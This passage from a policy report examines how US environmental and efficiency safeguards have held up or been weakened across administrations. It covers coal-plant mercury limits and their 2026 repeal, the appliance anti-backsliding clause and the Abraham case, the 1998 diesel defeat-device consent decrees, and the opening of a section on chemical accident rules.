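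This obstacle may be weaker for coal than it first appeared. For cancer, the threshold is a lifetime risk of one in a million for the person most exposed. The EPA's 2020 assessment found a maximum risk of nine in a million across coal- and oil-fired plants together, but no coal plant exceeded one in a million, so the higher risks must have come from oil-fired plants. A future administration might try to separate coal plants from oil plants, but it would still have to satisfy the Act's tests for harms other than cancer, which matter most for mercury.

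The legal scholar Dan Farber, in Legal Planet's *Constraints on Rollbacks*, attributes the limits' survival to the industry. He calls the EPA's decision a concession to reality, since plants had already made the major investments and did not want the rule disturbed. The evidence from 2020 cannot separate his explanation from the legal one, because by then plants had spent money on MATS and the court had ruled that the shortcut was illegal. Neither had happened when the Bush administration tried to remove power plants from the list.

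Westmoreland Mining Holdings, a coal producer which had no scrubber costs to recover, sued to have the limits struck down. It was expected to argue that the limits had no legal basis without the finding. Power companies, states, health groups and suppliers of pollution controls asked to join the case to defend the limits. In September 2020 the D.C. Circuit put the suit on hold. The Biden administration restored the finding in March 2023, and nobody challenged it in court. The second Trump administration has not reopened the finding.

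### The 2024 tightening and its repeal

In May 2024 the Biden administration tightened MATS, with most changes due to apply from July 2027. MATS limits the weight of pollutant a plant may emit per British thermal unit (Btu) of heat in its fuel.

| Requirement | 2012 rule | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Filterable particles, existing coal plants | 0.030 lb per million Btu | 0.010 lb per million Btu |
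| Mercury, plants burning lignite | 4.0 lb per trillion Btu | 1.2 lb per trillion Btu |
| Mercury, most other coal plants | 1.2 lb per trillion Btu | 1.2 lb per trillion Btu |
| Checking particle emissions | Quarterly chimney tests or a choice of continuous monitors | Continuous measurement of the particles themselves |

Lignite is a low-grade coal that about ten plants burn, mainly in North Dakota and Texas. The 2024 rule also ended a concession that let the cleanest plants test their particle emissions only once every three years.

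The EPA repealed these changes in February 2026, before their deadline, and the 2012 requirements remained. On particles, it argued that the tighter limit cost too much for what it removed. Only 37 generating units would have needed better controls. Those controls would have cost $93.7 million a year and removed 8.4 tons of toxic metals a year, at about $11 million a ton. The agency said this was far more than it had ever accepted for those metals in similar reviews of other industries. It also argued that cost should weigh more heavily because the 2012 limits had already brought the cancer risk from metals at every coal plant below one in a million.

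The EPA said that continuous monitoring was an unnecessary expense. It also said that the 2024 rule relied on too little data from lignite, a fuel whose mercury content varies widely.

The EPA says the repeal will save $670 million between 2028 and 2037 at a 3% discount rate, or about $78 million a year. At a 7% rate, the total is $490 million. The EPA did not put a dollar value on harm to health. Hart-Curran (2026), in *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards*, compares the EPA's estimate with the Biden administration's for the same decade, which counted $260 million in health benefits and $130 million in climate benefits against $790 million in costs. The 2024 rule's costs therefore exceeded the benefits that its supporters could price. They argued that reductions in mercury and other metals, which neither administration priced, were also valuable.

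The EPA expects the repeal to raise mercury emissions by 1,422 pounds, or 23%, in 2030. The original rule had a much larger effect, reducing emissions by about 25 tons a year after 2012, according to Reilly (2026) in *Trump spares power plants from mercury emissions clampdown*.

About two dozen health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit on 30 March 2026 (Borst, 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over power plant rollback*). A group of Democratic-led states and localities sued the next day, and the court combined the cases. In May the groups asked for a six-month pause so that the EPA could consider their request to reverse the repeal, but the agency and industry groups opposed the pause.

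Hart-Curran points to a weakness that resembles one in the airbag case. The EPA did not explain why it did not analyse any particle limit between 0.010 and 0.030, although most plants already met the stricter figure. On compliance, the agency replied that good performance by most plants did not make the cost reasonable for the rest.

### An industry on both sides

If the sunk-cost explanation is right, companies will defend requirements they have already paid to meet and resist those that would require new spending. The industry's reaction to the 2024 rule fits this fairly well. Rural electric cooperatives and other power companies joined coal interests and more than 20 states in suing to stop the rule. The Supreme Court refused to suspend it. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, welcomed the repeal and in the same statement praised the emission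 controls already in place.

The clearest example is the Colstrip plant in Montana. Earthjustice's *EPA Dismantles Protections for Mercury and Air Toxics From Power Plants* reports that critics describe it as the only plant of its kind without modern pollution controls. *Trump EPA cancels tighter mercury, air toxics standards for US coal plants* (Rives, 2026) reports that the 2024 rule would have required Colstrip to install new equipment, and that the repeal removed this requirement.

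The 93% of plants that already met the 2024 particle limit had little reason to defend it, even though only their dirtier rivals would have had to cut emissions. Their equipment satisfied the old rule too, so they had no extra investment to protect, and the new rule would have made many of them buy monitors. Money already spent on controls protected the limits that had prompted the spending, but not a stricter limit that the same equipment happened to meet.

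### The presidential exemptions

President Trump began exempting plants from the 2024 rule before the EPA repealed it. In March 2025 the agency invited companies to apply for exemptions by email. In April the president exempted 68 coal plants, and in July he added three more, as the White House's *Regulatory Relief for Certain Stationary Sources to Further Promote American Energy* records. The 71 plants are about a third of operating coal plants.

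*Regulatory Relief for Certain Stationary Sources To Promote American Energy* (Federal Register, 2025) exempts the plants from the 2024 requirements between July 2027 and July 2029, but they must still meet the 2012 limits throughout. Because the 2024 rule has been repealed, the exemptions will matter only if a court restores it. Environmental groups have also sued over the exemptions, but those cases are on hold until the court decides the challenge to the repeal.

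The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF, 2026) went to court to obtain the companies' requests and concluded that many undercut the president's finding that the technology to comply was not available. The Big Stone plant in South Dakota reported particle emissions of 0.0003 and 0.0005 lb per million Btu in its last two qualifying tests, at most a twentieth of the new limit. Ameren asked to be excused only from continuous monitoring at two Missouri plants, but the president exempted both plants from the entire 2024 rule.

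Some plants already had the monitors. The Cardinal plant in Ohio runs them on two units under a 2007 consent decree, and the Healy plant in Alaska has a similar decree from 2012. Neither the exemptions nor the repeal cancels those court orders.

### Equipment that costs money to run

The money already spent on controls may stop a plant's owner from lobbying for repeal, but it gives the owner no reason to keep the controls running after a repeal. Suppose a plant has spent $200 million on controls that cost $10 million a year to run. Switching them off after a repeal would still save $10 million a year.

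The temptation to shut off controls depends on the equipment. Plants are probably most likely to stop using activated carbon injection, because the injector is cheap compared with a scrubber and the plant must keep buying carbon. State regulators might also ask why customers should pay for carbon that no law requires. The Congressional Research Service noted that during the 2020 litigation, some people feared plants would shut off their controls if a court struck down the limits. The Edison Electric Institute said its members would keep running theirs, but the limits were still in force, so members had to meet them anyway.

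No court struck down the limits, so that fear remains untested. The nearest thing to a test came in 2025, when the exemptions signalled a more lenient attitude. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that is suing over the exemptions, reports in *Coal Pollution Spiked After Trump Administration’s “Free Pass to Pollute”* (2026) that sulphur dioxide emissions rose by 24% at the exempted plants and 12.6% at the others. Because emissions rose faster than electricity output, the group inferred that some owners had turned their controls down or off.

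The evidence for this is thin. The exemptions had not started, and they never covered the 2012 limits. No plant is known to have switched off its controls. *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* (Reilly, 2026) reports that coal plants' sulphur dioxide emissions rose by 18% while coal generation rose by 13%. More than a tenth of that increase in emissions came from one Texas plant, Limestone, whose owner blames a broken monitor and EPA rules for filling in missing data. Without Limestone, the national rise would have been about 16%, not far above the growth in generation.

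Mercury emissions are a more direct test, and they suggest that there was no widespread shutdown of mercury controls. Foster (2026), in *While Trump administration boosts coal, mercury pollution is rising*, reports that coal plants released 9% more mercury in 2025. Generation grew by 13%, so they emitted slightly less mercury per unit of electricity than the year before. However, a national total could hide a few plants that cut back on controls.

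Particle controls will be harder to check because plants no longer have to monitor their emissions of particles continuously. The cleanest plants can again go three years between chimney tests, each lasting about three hours.

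## Appliance efficiency standards: a statute that forbids weakening

Energy limits for appliances such as air conditioners and ovens are not safety requirements, but this report includes them because the law behind them, the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, contains the clearest American example of an anti-backsliding clause. Administrations have been trying to get around that clause since 2001. A legal barrier and money already spent both helped to keep the mercury limits at coal plants in place, but when the appliance clause faced its main test in court, the manufacturers' trade body wanted the weaker standard.

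### What the clause forbids

Congress passed the act in 1975, after the oil embargo, and at first relied mainly on efficiency labels. In 1978 it told the new Department of Energy to set binding standards. The department missed several deadlines, and in 1983 it decided that none of the nine appliances Congress had given priority needed a standard. In 1985, with no standards yet in place, a federal appeals court found no support for that decision in the department's own evidence. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and appliance makers negotiated a compromise, which Congress enacted in 1987.

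The 1987 law set efficiency levels for named appliances and dates by which the department had to consider changing them. It also added the anti-backsliding clause, 42 U.S.C. 6295(o)(1), which bars the Energy Secretary from prescribing "any amended standard" that lets a covered product use more energy or be less efficient. For showerheads, taps, toilets and urinals, the clause also applies to water use. Covered products are those that Congress listed and any that the department has added.

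The clause only prevents standards from being weakened, so the act relies on deadlines to strengthen them. Since 2007 the department has had to review each standard within six years and either propose a stricter one or publish a finding that no change is needed. After such a finding, it must review the standard again within three years. Anyone may sue if the department misses a deadline for issuing a rule.

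The department misses many of its rulemaking deadlines. Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026) reports that 33 rulemakings were late in 2021, equal to about half the standards in the programme. The department agreed in a consent decree to release 20 final rules during 2023 and 2024.

### When the lock closes

The clause does not specify when a new standard can no longer be weakened. That gap led to *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

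The case concerned central air conditioners, which the department rates by their seasonal energy efficiency ratio (SEER), the cooling a unit delivers over a season divided by the electricity it uses. Congress had set the minimum for the main type at 10. In the last days of the Clinton administration, the department finished a rule that raised it to 13 and gave manufacturers until January 2006 to comply. The rule appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 22 January 2001, two days after George W. Bush took office.

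In February the department postponed the rule's effective date without taking public comment. The manufacturers' trade body asked it to reconsider, and in April the department suspended the rule indefinitely. In May 2002 it lowered the minimum rating from 13 to 12. For the same amount of cooling, a unit rated 13 uses about 23% less electricity than one rated 10, and a unit rated 12 about 17% less.

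To make the change lawful, the department also issued a definition under which the ban on weakening applied to a standard only from its effective date or from when the department finished any reconsideration, whichever came later. The department had suspended the effective date of the 13 standard and was still reconsidering it, so by this definition the ban had never applied to it.

Ten states and several consumer and environmental groups challenged the replacement, and in January 2004 the court restored the original standard. It held that the ban on weakening a standard applies once the department publishes the final rule. The act requires the department to publish standards, so publication fulfils that duty and makes the standard the required minimum, even if manufacturers have years to meet it.

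The judges rejected the compliance date as the start of the ban on weakening a standard because Congress had scheduled some reviews before compliance was due. A heat-pump standard due for publication in 1994 would not have bound manufacturers until 2002, but the next review was due by 2001. If the ban began only in 2002, the department could have used the second review to undo the result of the first. The department's own definition had a similar flaw, since it would have let the department keep a standard open to weakening forever by suspending it or repeatedly reconsidering it. The court also found that the department had no inherent power to reconsider a published standard. Anyone who thought a standard too strict had 60 days to challenge it in an appeals court.

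The department and the manufacturers decided not to appeal, according to BuildingGreen's *Air-Conditioner SEER 13 Standard Now Final* (2004), and the standard took effect in 2006. This is better evidence for the clause than the mercury case was for the ban on delisting power plants, because neither sunk compliance costs nor industry support can explain the result. The manufacturers still had two years before they had to comply, and their trade body had joined the case on the government's side.

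The ruling made the date of publication much more important. In 2016 the department completed four more standards but had not published them when the first Trump administration took office, and the new officials did not publish them. California and the NRDC sued, and a court ordered the department to do so. It published the standards in January 2020, more than three years after officials had signed them.

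### The rollback that began in 2025

Early in 2025, President Trump publicly told the head of the EPA to bring back his first-term rules on showers, toilets, dishwashers, light bulbs and other products. Legal Planet's *Legal Safeguards Against Deregulation* points out that the EPA does not set these standards and that the clause forbids the Energy Department from weakening them.

On 12 May the Energy Department announced that it would eliminate or reduce 47 regulations, citing the president's order on expiry dates. The Congressional Research Service counts 24 actions on energy and water standards. *DOE Proposes Rescission of Conservation Standards for Several Covered Products* (2025), a notice from the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, lists some of them. For example, battery chargers would lose their efficiency standards, and the water limits for commercial ice makers would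 return to the level in the statute.

In *Energy Conservation Program* (2025), a proposal on external power supplies (the adapters for laptops and phones), the Department of Energy argues that cancelling a standard in full does not amount to prescribing an amended one. It adds that even if it did, the clause only prevents standards from falling below the levels that Congress itself set.

*Abraham* is hard to reconcile with either argument. In that case the department accepted that the clause would limit any new proceeding to amend or rescind a standard. Its replacement level of 12 was also above the 10 Congress had set, so under the 2025 reading the court should have allowed it. The department relies on a Senate committee's statement that new standards may not be less than "those established by the legislation". Read alone, those words favour the department, but the Second Circuit quoted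 them in 2004 and still ruled against it.

Other appeals courts don't have to follow *Abraham*, but since *Loper Bright* they don't have to defer to the department either. The department has a better case on water. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025) notes that in 2024 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, doubted that Congress had let the department limit water use in dishwashers and washing machines.

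Little of the May 2025 package had become final by late August 2026. The Congressional Research Service lists 21 of the 24 actions as proposals and one as a request for information. The other two were final rules that deregulated their product categories. In April 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) also finished a rule on power supplies, which removed reporting duties for exempt models but did not change any efficiency level. Since most of the proposals are not final, courts have had few chances to rule on the department's new reading.

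The department has meanwhile tried to make new standards rarer. In July 2026 it proposed to issue a standard only if it would cut a product's energy use by 10% or save 2 quadrillion British thermal units over 30 years. The clause does not prevent this, because declining to tighten a standard does not weaken it. The Congressional Research Service tested a lower threshold from 2020 against 26 rulemakings completed between 2013 and 2017. That threshold would have blocked 14 of them, which accounted for only 8% of the energy saved.

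Manufacturers welcomed a more predictable process, but *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes* (Walton, 2026) reports that they opposed applying the changes to standards already finalised. Like the utilities, they seem to want fewer new requirements without reopening the old ones.

### Ways around the clause

The Department of Energy can leave a standard unchanged but alter which products it covers. In April 2025 it withdrew the definition that treated a fixture with several nozzles as one showerhead (Department of Energy, 2025). The statute still limits each showerhead to 2.5 gallons a minute, but a manufacturer can now argue that a fixture with four nozzles may use 10. In 2020 the first Trump administration put dishwashers and laundry machines with short cycles into new classes that had no standards. The Biden administration abolished those classes, but the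 Fifth Circuit held in 2024 that the abolition was arbitrary and capricious.

A further proposal would drop the standards for compact clothes washers completely. The department says it probably never had authority over them, because the level Congress set was for "standard-size" washers. If a court agrees that a product was never covered, the clause forbidding weaker standards does not apply to it.

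An efficiency standard is a score on a prescribed test, so an easier test can weaken the standard less visibly, without changing the number. To prevent this, the act requires the department to adjust the standard when a new test would change the measured result. Delay is harder to prevent because the department needs a suitable test before it can apply a new standard. The department can also grant a waiver to a manufacturer whose product does not suit the test and exempt very small manufacturers for up to two years, but both kinds of relief are too narrow for a general rollback.

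The clause also does not require the department to punish violators. The maximum penalty is $575 per violation, and the department can count each unit sold as a violation, so a firm that sold 20,000 substandard units would face up to $11.5 million. But *U.S. Supreme Court Reopens DOE's Rarely Challenged Efficiency Standards* (Neustater, Welling and Mann, 2026) says that firms often settle for a small fraction of the maximum, sometimes well under 10%. These settlements are confidential, so outsiders could have trouble noticing if the department reduced enforcement.

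A court can also strike down a standard despite the clause, which gives an administration a reason to stop defending standards it dislikes. Starting in December 2028, a 2023 rule will require new gas furnaces to turn at least 95% of their fuel's energy into heat. Only condensing furnaces, which recover heat from their exhaust, can do this, and they need different vents from other furnaces. Gas trade associations argued that the rule violated another part of the act, which protects products with distinct "performance characteristics" from being forced off the market. The D.C. Circuit upheld the standard in November 2025, along with one for commercial water heaters.

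The government then changed sides and told the Supreme Court that it now agreed with the gas associations (Sauer, McArthur and colleagues, 2026, *Brief for the Federal Respondents*). New York and several advocacy groups argued in opposition that the clause would bar a repeal, and that the department should attempt one openly if it thought otherwise (James, Underwood and colleagues, 2026, *Brief in Opposition for Intervenor Respondents*). In June 2026 the Supreme Court set aside the D.C. Circuit's decision and told that court to reconsider in light of the government's new position (*American Gas Association v. Department of Energy*, 2026). Both standards remain in force in the meantime.

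Standards issued through a shortened procedure are easier to attack in this way. The Biden administration issued its 2024 standards for ovens and stoves as a "direct final rule", without first inviting comment. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled for the states that had challenged it. The standards would have applied from January 2028 (Farah, 2026, *Court nixes Biden-era efficiency rule for cooking appliances*). The department must now reconsider them.

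Congress can get around the clause most reliably, because it can override its own law. In 2025 it used the Congressional Review Act to cancel stricter standards for tankless gas water heaters, walk-in coolers and freezers, and commercial refrigerators, so the older standards still apply to those products. It also cancelled a rule on certification, labelling and enforcement.

In February 2026 the House of Representatives passed a broader bill, H.R. 4626, which would let the Energy Secretary revoke standards and would end the six-year reviews. According to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) committee report on the bill, a revoked standard would still count under the section of the act that preempts state standards, so states might be unable to replace it with their own. The bill is now before a Senate committee. The House passed a similar bill in the previous Congress, but it did not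 become law.

### Why such clauses are rare

Lawmakers who expect their own party to run an agency one day have little reason to limit its discretion. But by 1987 Congress had watched the department avoid its duties for a decade, and environmentalists and manufacturers both supported a deal. Settled national standards also let manufacturers plan production. This combination is unusual. The Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act have anti-backsliding provisions too, but the main ones are narrower, protecting things such as pollution controls in areas with dirty air and the terms of existing discharge permits.

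Efficiency also suits such a clause because it is measured by a number. A standard of 12 is clearly weaker than a standard of 13. If a new inspection routine had fewer visits but more thorough tests, it would be much harder to say whether it was weaker than the old one.

The clause prevents the department from relaxing a standard even if it turns out to be too strict. Supply House Times' *Air Conditioner Standard Set at 13 SEER* reports that air-conditioner makers in the *Abraham* dispute warned that more expensive units would lead people to keep inefficient old ones, and that some poor or elderly people would go without cooling. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, complained in its *Amicus Brief in NRDC vs Spencer Abraham* that the outgoing administration had rushed the rule and that the clause would prevent a proper review of the harm to consumers. The complaint about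 haste has some force whether or not 13 SEER was the right level, because if publication locks in a standard, an outgoing administration has a strong reason to publish before it leaves.

Forecasts of a standard's benefits can also be far off. In 2016 the department estimated that the strictest option for industrial pumps would save 0.38 quadrillion British thermal units over 30 years, but in 2021 it cut the estimate by about a third, to 0.25. A lower estimate does not by itself make a standard a mistake, but if the costs of a locked standard turned out to exceed its benefits, the department could not lower it without Congress.

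## Diesel engines: emission controls required by court decree

A consent decree covers only the parties to one lawsuit, while the ban on weakening appliance standards covers every product the Energy Department regulates. But the parties cannot change a decree without a judge's approval. In 1998 the Clinton administration used consent decrees to make nearly all the companies selling heavy truck engines in America reduce the engines' emissions. The main deadline fell in October 2002 under George W. Bush, whose administration had lowered the air-conditioner standard a few months earlier.

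### Clean in the laboratory, dirty on the road

Before a company can sell a new engine, it must get EPA certification by showing that the engine passes a 20-minute laboratory test. In the 1990s, the limit for nitrogen oxides, which form smog and fine particles, became 4.0 grams per brake horsepower-hour. A brake horsepower-hour is the work an engine does by running at one horsepower for an hour.

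By then, computers controlled when fuel entered the cylinders. Injecting it earlier saves fuel but produces more nitrogen oxides. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, the EPA alleged that from 1987 to 1998 manufacturers programmed engines to inject fuel earlier on the highway, which raised emissions to two or three times the limit. The laboratory test could not detect such software, legally known as a defeat device, because the timing stayed normal during the test.

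The EPA found the problem in 1997 when it tested one company's engine. According to the Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998), 1.3 million engines were affected. In 1998 alone they emitted more than 1.3 million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, 6% of the total from American vehicles and industry. The seven companies, Caterpillar, Cummins, Detroit Diesel, Mack, Navistar, Renault and Volvo, together had 95% of the market. They did not admit to breaking the law and argued that the EPA's rules had not clearly prohibited what they did.

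### From complaint to court order

A consent decree starts with a lawsuit in which the government files a complaint listing the alleged violations, often on the same day as a settlement the two sides have already negotiated. The diesel negotiations took about a year. The companies had a strong reason to settle, because the EPA could have shut down their assembly lines by refusing to certify their existing engines.

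The government then publishes the proposed decree for 30 days of public comment, and can withdraw its consent if the comments reveal a serious problem. Next, a judge decides whether the decree is fair, reasonable and in the public interest. The decree remains a proposal until the judge enters it. Judge Henry Kennedy, who handled the diesel cases, could accept or reject the decrees but not rewrite them, according to Transport Topics' *U.S. Urges Judge to Back EPA Engine Settlement*. He entered them on 1 July 1999, more than eight months after the government filed them.

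A decree is a court order, so a company that breaks it must answer to the judge, who keeps control of the case until the decree ends. An ordinary settlement is a contract, which the two sides can drop whenever they both want to. If one side breaks it, the other generally has to bring a new lawsuit.

Caterpillar's decree, for example, kept the old laboratory test and added two requirements (copy published by the EPA, 2013). Engines had to pass a European test that runs them at 13 fixed combinations of speed and load, plus up to three more that the EPA could choose. They also had to stay under a cap on emissions in normal driving, averaged over as little as 30 seconds. The limits tightened in stages, with exceptions for conditions such as starting a cold engine.

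| Caterpillar engines built from | Old laboratory test | European test | Cap in normal driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 1998 (heaviest trucks) | 4.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 31 July 1999 (smaller trucks and buses) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 October 2002 (all) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |

The figures are grams of nitrogen oxides per brake horsepower-hour, and those for 2002 also include unburned hydrocarbons. The 2002 limit was due to apply to the whole industry from January 2004, so the decrees brought it forward by 15 months. The EPA expected this early start to prevent 1.2 million tons of nitrogen oxide emissions over 25 years.

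Caterpillar also had to spend $2 million on testing engines in use, much of it on the road. At least one of the proposed routes had to include 15 minutes at 65 miles per hour or more, the kind of driving in which the old engines had polluted most.

Caterpillar had to appoint a compliance auditor from its own staff, subject to the government's approval. The auditor needed ten years' experience with diesel engines, could not help develop the new ones, and reported directly to the chief executive. Every quarter, the auditor had to send the government a report, which the company could not review first, on whether Caterpillar was likely to meet its deadlines and was spending enough to do so.

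The companies paid a total of $83.4 million in civil penalties. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, reported that individual penalties ranged from $2.9 million to $25 million, the amount Caterpillar paid. The companies also agreed to spend $109.5 million on other projects to cut pollution. Caterpillar (2003) estimated that one of its projects, on engines for construction machinery and other off-road equipment, had already prevented 14,060 tons of nitrogen oxides.

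The decrees set stipulated penalties, which are fines agreed in advance, for future violations. Caterpillar would owe $1,000 for each day it failed to name an auditor and $500 for each engine with an undisclosed defeat device. If an engine exceeded the 2002 limit, the company could still sell it by paying a penalty calculated to match what its competitors had spent on complying.

The decree's requirements for certifying highway engines were due to lapse by the end of 2004, but engines already sold had to stay within their limits for the rest of their official useful lives. The whole decree could end only when Caterpillar had certified that it had met all its obligations and the judge agreed. By then the EPA had written similar tests into its general rules, starting with the 2007 model year, so manufacturers still had to meet them after the decrees ended.

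Truck owners, who would pay for the new engines, objected to the way the government had made these requirements. An official of the California Trucking Association complained that the EPA and the manufacturers had "cut a deal in a back room". The complaint has some merit, because the public could comment on the decrees only after their terms were settled, and the judge had to accept or reject them as a whole.

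### The October 2002 deadline

In early 2001 several manufacturers asked the new administration to postpone the deadline. Most were relying on a system that cools some of the exhaust and feeds it back into the engine, which lowers the burning temperature. The EPA was worried about how the system would work in practice, and negotiations began. But in March Caterpillar abandoned the system for a different technology that would not be ready in time, and in April Cummins announced that it would meet the deadline. Mack soon said the same. In June the EPA told all the manufacturers that it would not agree to a change. The Justice Department took the same position, Heavy Duty Trucking reported.

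Caterpillar and Detroit Diesel took the dispute to Judge Kennedy in 2002. To win, they had to meet the test from *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). In that case, a Boston sheriff had agreed to hold prisoners in single cells and then had more prisoners than expected. The Supreme Court held that a judge may modify a decree if a significant change in circumstances makes it much more onerous, unworkable or harmful to the public interest. The modification must fit the change, and a party usually cannot rely on a change it foresaw when it signed.

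The two companies said the cost had changed. The EPA had once estimated that the 2002 limit would cost $300 to $800 an engine, but in January 2002 it put the cost at $8,943, and the companies put it at $14,189. The EPA replied that its earlier estimate was for going from 4.0 grams to 2.5, while the later one started from 6.0 grams, which was closer to what the engines had actually been emitting. On a like-for-like basis, the EPA said, the cost had risen by 22%.

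The companies also predicted that truckers would rush to buy 48,000 old-style trucks before the deadline and then stop buying, which would keep dirty engines on the road and cancel much of the benefit. Buyers did stock up, according to DieselNet (2004). But the EPA had already allowed for 37,500 early purchases, and when it reran its figures with many of the companies' assumptions, it found that the deadline would still prevent about a million tons of emissions.

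In September 2002, less than a month before the deadline, Kennedy refused to change the decrees. He found that the parties had expected costs to rise, since the decrees provided penalties for late engines and ruled out unexpected expense as an excuse. He also gave weight to the companies that had complied. Cummins had filed a brief opposing any delay, arguing that it would put the company at a severe disadvantage after its investment. Owners of coal plants in competitive markets had much the same reason to defend the mercury limits.

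Detroit Diesel was already certifying engines that met the deadline and had sued because of the effect on its customers, according to CCJ's *Court upholds EPA consent decree*. Caterpillar instead paid penalties while it finished developing compliant engines, and expected the penalties to total $37 million in 2003, according to Heavy Duty Trucking (2003). It had told investors in 2002 that the penalties would have a "relatively immaterial impact" that year. So the deadline survived in law and was enforced, but for a year or so one large manufacturer could pay to keep selling noncompliant engines.

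The administration's refusal to grant a delay is good evidence that a decree can survive a change of president, but not that the decree compelled the refusal. The Bush EPA seems to have wanted cleaner trucks anyway, since in early 2001 it had also kept a much stricter Clinton-era rule for diesel engines starting in 2007, which no decree required it to do. And because the same limit was due to apply to everyone in January 2004, even giving in completely would have gained the manufacturers at most 15 months.

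### Volvo's engines from Sweden

The decrees also moved a limit for off-road engines of 300 to 750 horsepower from the 2006 model year to 2005. Volvo broke this term, and the case lasted until 2014. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, an appeal by Volvo's lawyers, Hollingsworth, Fowler and colleagues (2014), reprints the D.C. Circuit's opinion.

Volvo Penta, a Volvo subsidiary, had certified 8,354 engines for 2005 that met only the older limit. The decree bound another Volvo company and covered every engine built at that company's factories for which anyone sought an American certificate. Penta built its engines at one of those factories, in Skövde, Sweden. Penta itself had not signed the decree, and when a California official asked about it in 2004, a Penta engineer replied that the company was independent and not covered.

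The EPA had approved the engines without noticing the problem. The agency learned of it in September 2005 from Caterpillar, which was bound by the same terms. In July 2008, in the last months of the Bush administration, the government demanded $72 million from Volvo. In 2012 a district judge ordered Volvo to pay, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the order in July 2014, nearly 16 years after the settlement.

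The case also shows how a decree differs from a contract. The clause on stipulated penalties was so badly drafted that, read literally, it did not cover off-road engines. The district judge said that with an ordinary contract he would have had to look for evidence of what the parties meant, but because this was a decree, he could devise his own remedy for the breach. He used the penalty formula anyway, partly so that Volvo would not gain an advantage over competitors that had complied or paid.

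Volvo objected that 7,262 of the engines had never entered the United States, where the Clean Air Act applies. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument, ruling that a manufacturer accepts American jurisdiction when it asks for American certificates. California, which had its own agreement with Volvo, received $14.4 million, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Volvo Powertrain Corp. Settlement*.

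The duty covered only about a year of production, but Volvo's liability for breaking it lasted much longer. The Bush administration demanded payment, and the Obama administration pursued the case until it won.

### When the government wants to end a decree

A decree is weaker when it binds a government. In *Horne v. Flores* (2009), a case about court orders on teaching English to pupils in Arizona, the Supreme Court warned that long-running orders can tie officials to their predecessors' policies. By five votes to four, it told judges to be flexible when a state or local government asks for relief from an order, and to consider whether the government now obeys the law in another way. This reasoning would help an engine company less, because it rests on the right of voters to change policy through elections.

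When the government is the plaintiff, it may be able to relax a decree without persuading a judge, by no longer asking for penalties. Caterpillar's decree let the government waive stipulated penalties "in its unreviewable discretion". The decree also gave outsiders no rights and excluded the new emission limits from the part of the Clean Air Act that lets citizens sue. If the Bush administration had quietly ignored late engines, Cummins could have complained but would have had trouble getting a judge to act.

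Whether a judge has entered a decree can determine whether it survives a change of administration. In the last weeks of the Biden administration, Louisville and Minneapolis agreed to decrees reforming their police, following the 2020 killings of Breonna Taylor and George Floyd. No judge had entered either decree when the Justice Department asked in May 2025 to dismiss both cases. The Minneapolis judge dismissed that city's case within a week, and the Louisville judge later dismissed the other.

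Baltimore was in a similar position in 2017. It had signed a police decree days before President Obama left office, and the first Trump administration asked the judge for more time to review it. The judge refused and entered the decree that April, but in that case the government had not asked to drop the lawsuit.

The agreement on sewage in Lowndes County, Alabama, had even less protection. Many residents have no working sewage system, and waste collects in their yards. In 2023 the Alabama Department of Public Health settled a federal civil rights investigation by promising, among other things, to help people get septic systems. Because neither side took the agreement to court, the Justice Department needed nobody's permission to end it. It did so in April 2025, citing the president's order against diversity programmes. The state said it would continue the work until the money ran out.

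Even a long-standing court order can end easily if all the parties agree. The federal government sued in 1966 to desegregate the schools of Plaquemines Parish, Louisiana, and won a court order. In April 2025 the Justice Department and the state jointly ended the case, saying it had been inactive for half a century.

### Other plaintiffs

A second plaintiff can prevent this, because the government cannot give up someone else's rights. For example, migrant children sued over their detention, and a federal court approved and still supervises the resulting 1997 settlement. In May 2025 the Trump administration asked the court to end the settlement, but the children's lawyers opposed the request and the judge refused it that August.

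States can also supervise police through court-approved agreements. Minneapolis is still bound by a separate police agreement that Minnesota's human rights department obtained and a state court approved in 2023, so the federal withdrawal did not free the city from supervision. Louisville had no such agreement. It announced its own reform plan, with a monitor the city would hire, but a later mayor could abandon that plan.

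California had a parallel agreement with the engine manufacturers and was not a party to the federal decrees. The agreement was only a contract, but the federal government could not waive it. The California Air Resources Board certified some of Caterpillar's engines on the condition that penalties would apply from the first engine built. It also joined the litigation against Volvo to enforce its own agreement.

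Some environmental decrees have several plaintiffs from the start. The 2007 decree that requires continuous particle monitors at the Cardinal coal plant in Ohio came from a case that the federal government, eight states and 13 environmental groups brought against American Electric Power. If the EPA stopped enforcing the monitor requirement, any of those states or groups could ask the judge to enforce it. They would first have to learn of a violation, which can be difficult for outsiders. Even the EPA, which had the certification papers for Volvo's engines on file, needed a tip from a competitor to learn of Volvo's violation.

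## Chemical plant accident rules: audits and hazard analysis that were repeatedly reversed

The diesel decree let Caterpillar choose a compliance auditor from its own staff, but a rule the EPA issued in January 2017 required chemical plants to bring in an outside auditor after a serious accident. Nearly ten years later, no plant has had to do so under that rule or its successor, because plants have never reached the compliance date. The EPA has adopted the requirement twice, repealed it once and is now proposing to repeal it again or narrow it.

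The audits were an addition to an older set of accident rules, which has lasted since the 1990s.

### The programme Congress ordered

In 1989 a series of explosions at a Phillips chemical complex in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 employees. The next year Congress amended the Clean Air Act and ordered two sets of rules on chemical accidents. OSHA, which protects workers, issued its process safety management standard in 1992. The EPA, which is responsible for the surrounding community, issued the Risk Management Program in 1996, more than two years after the act's deadline.

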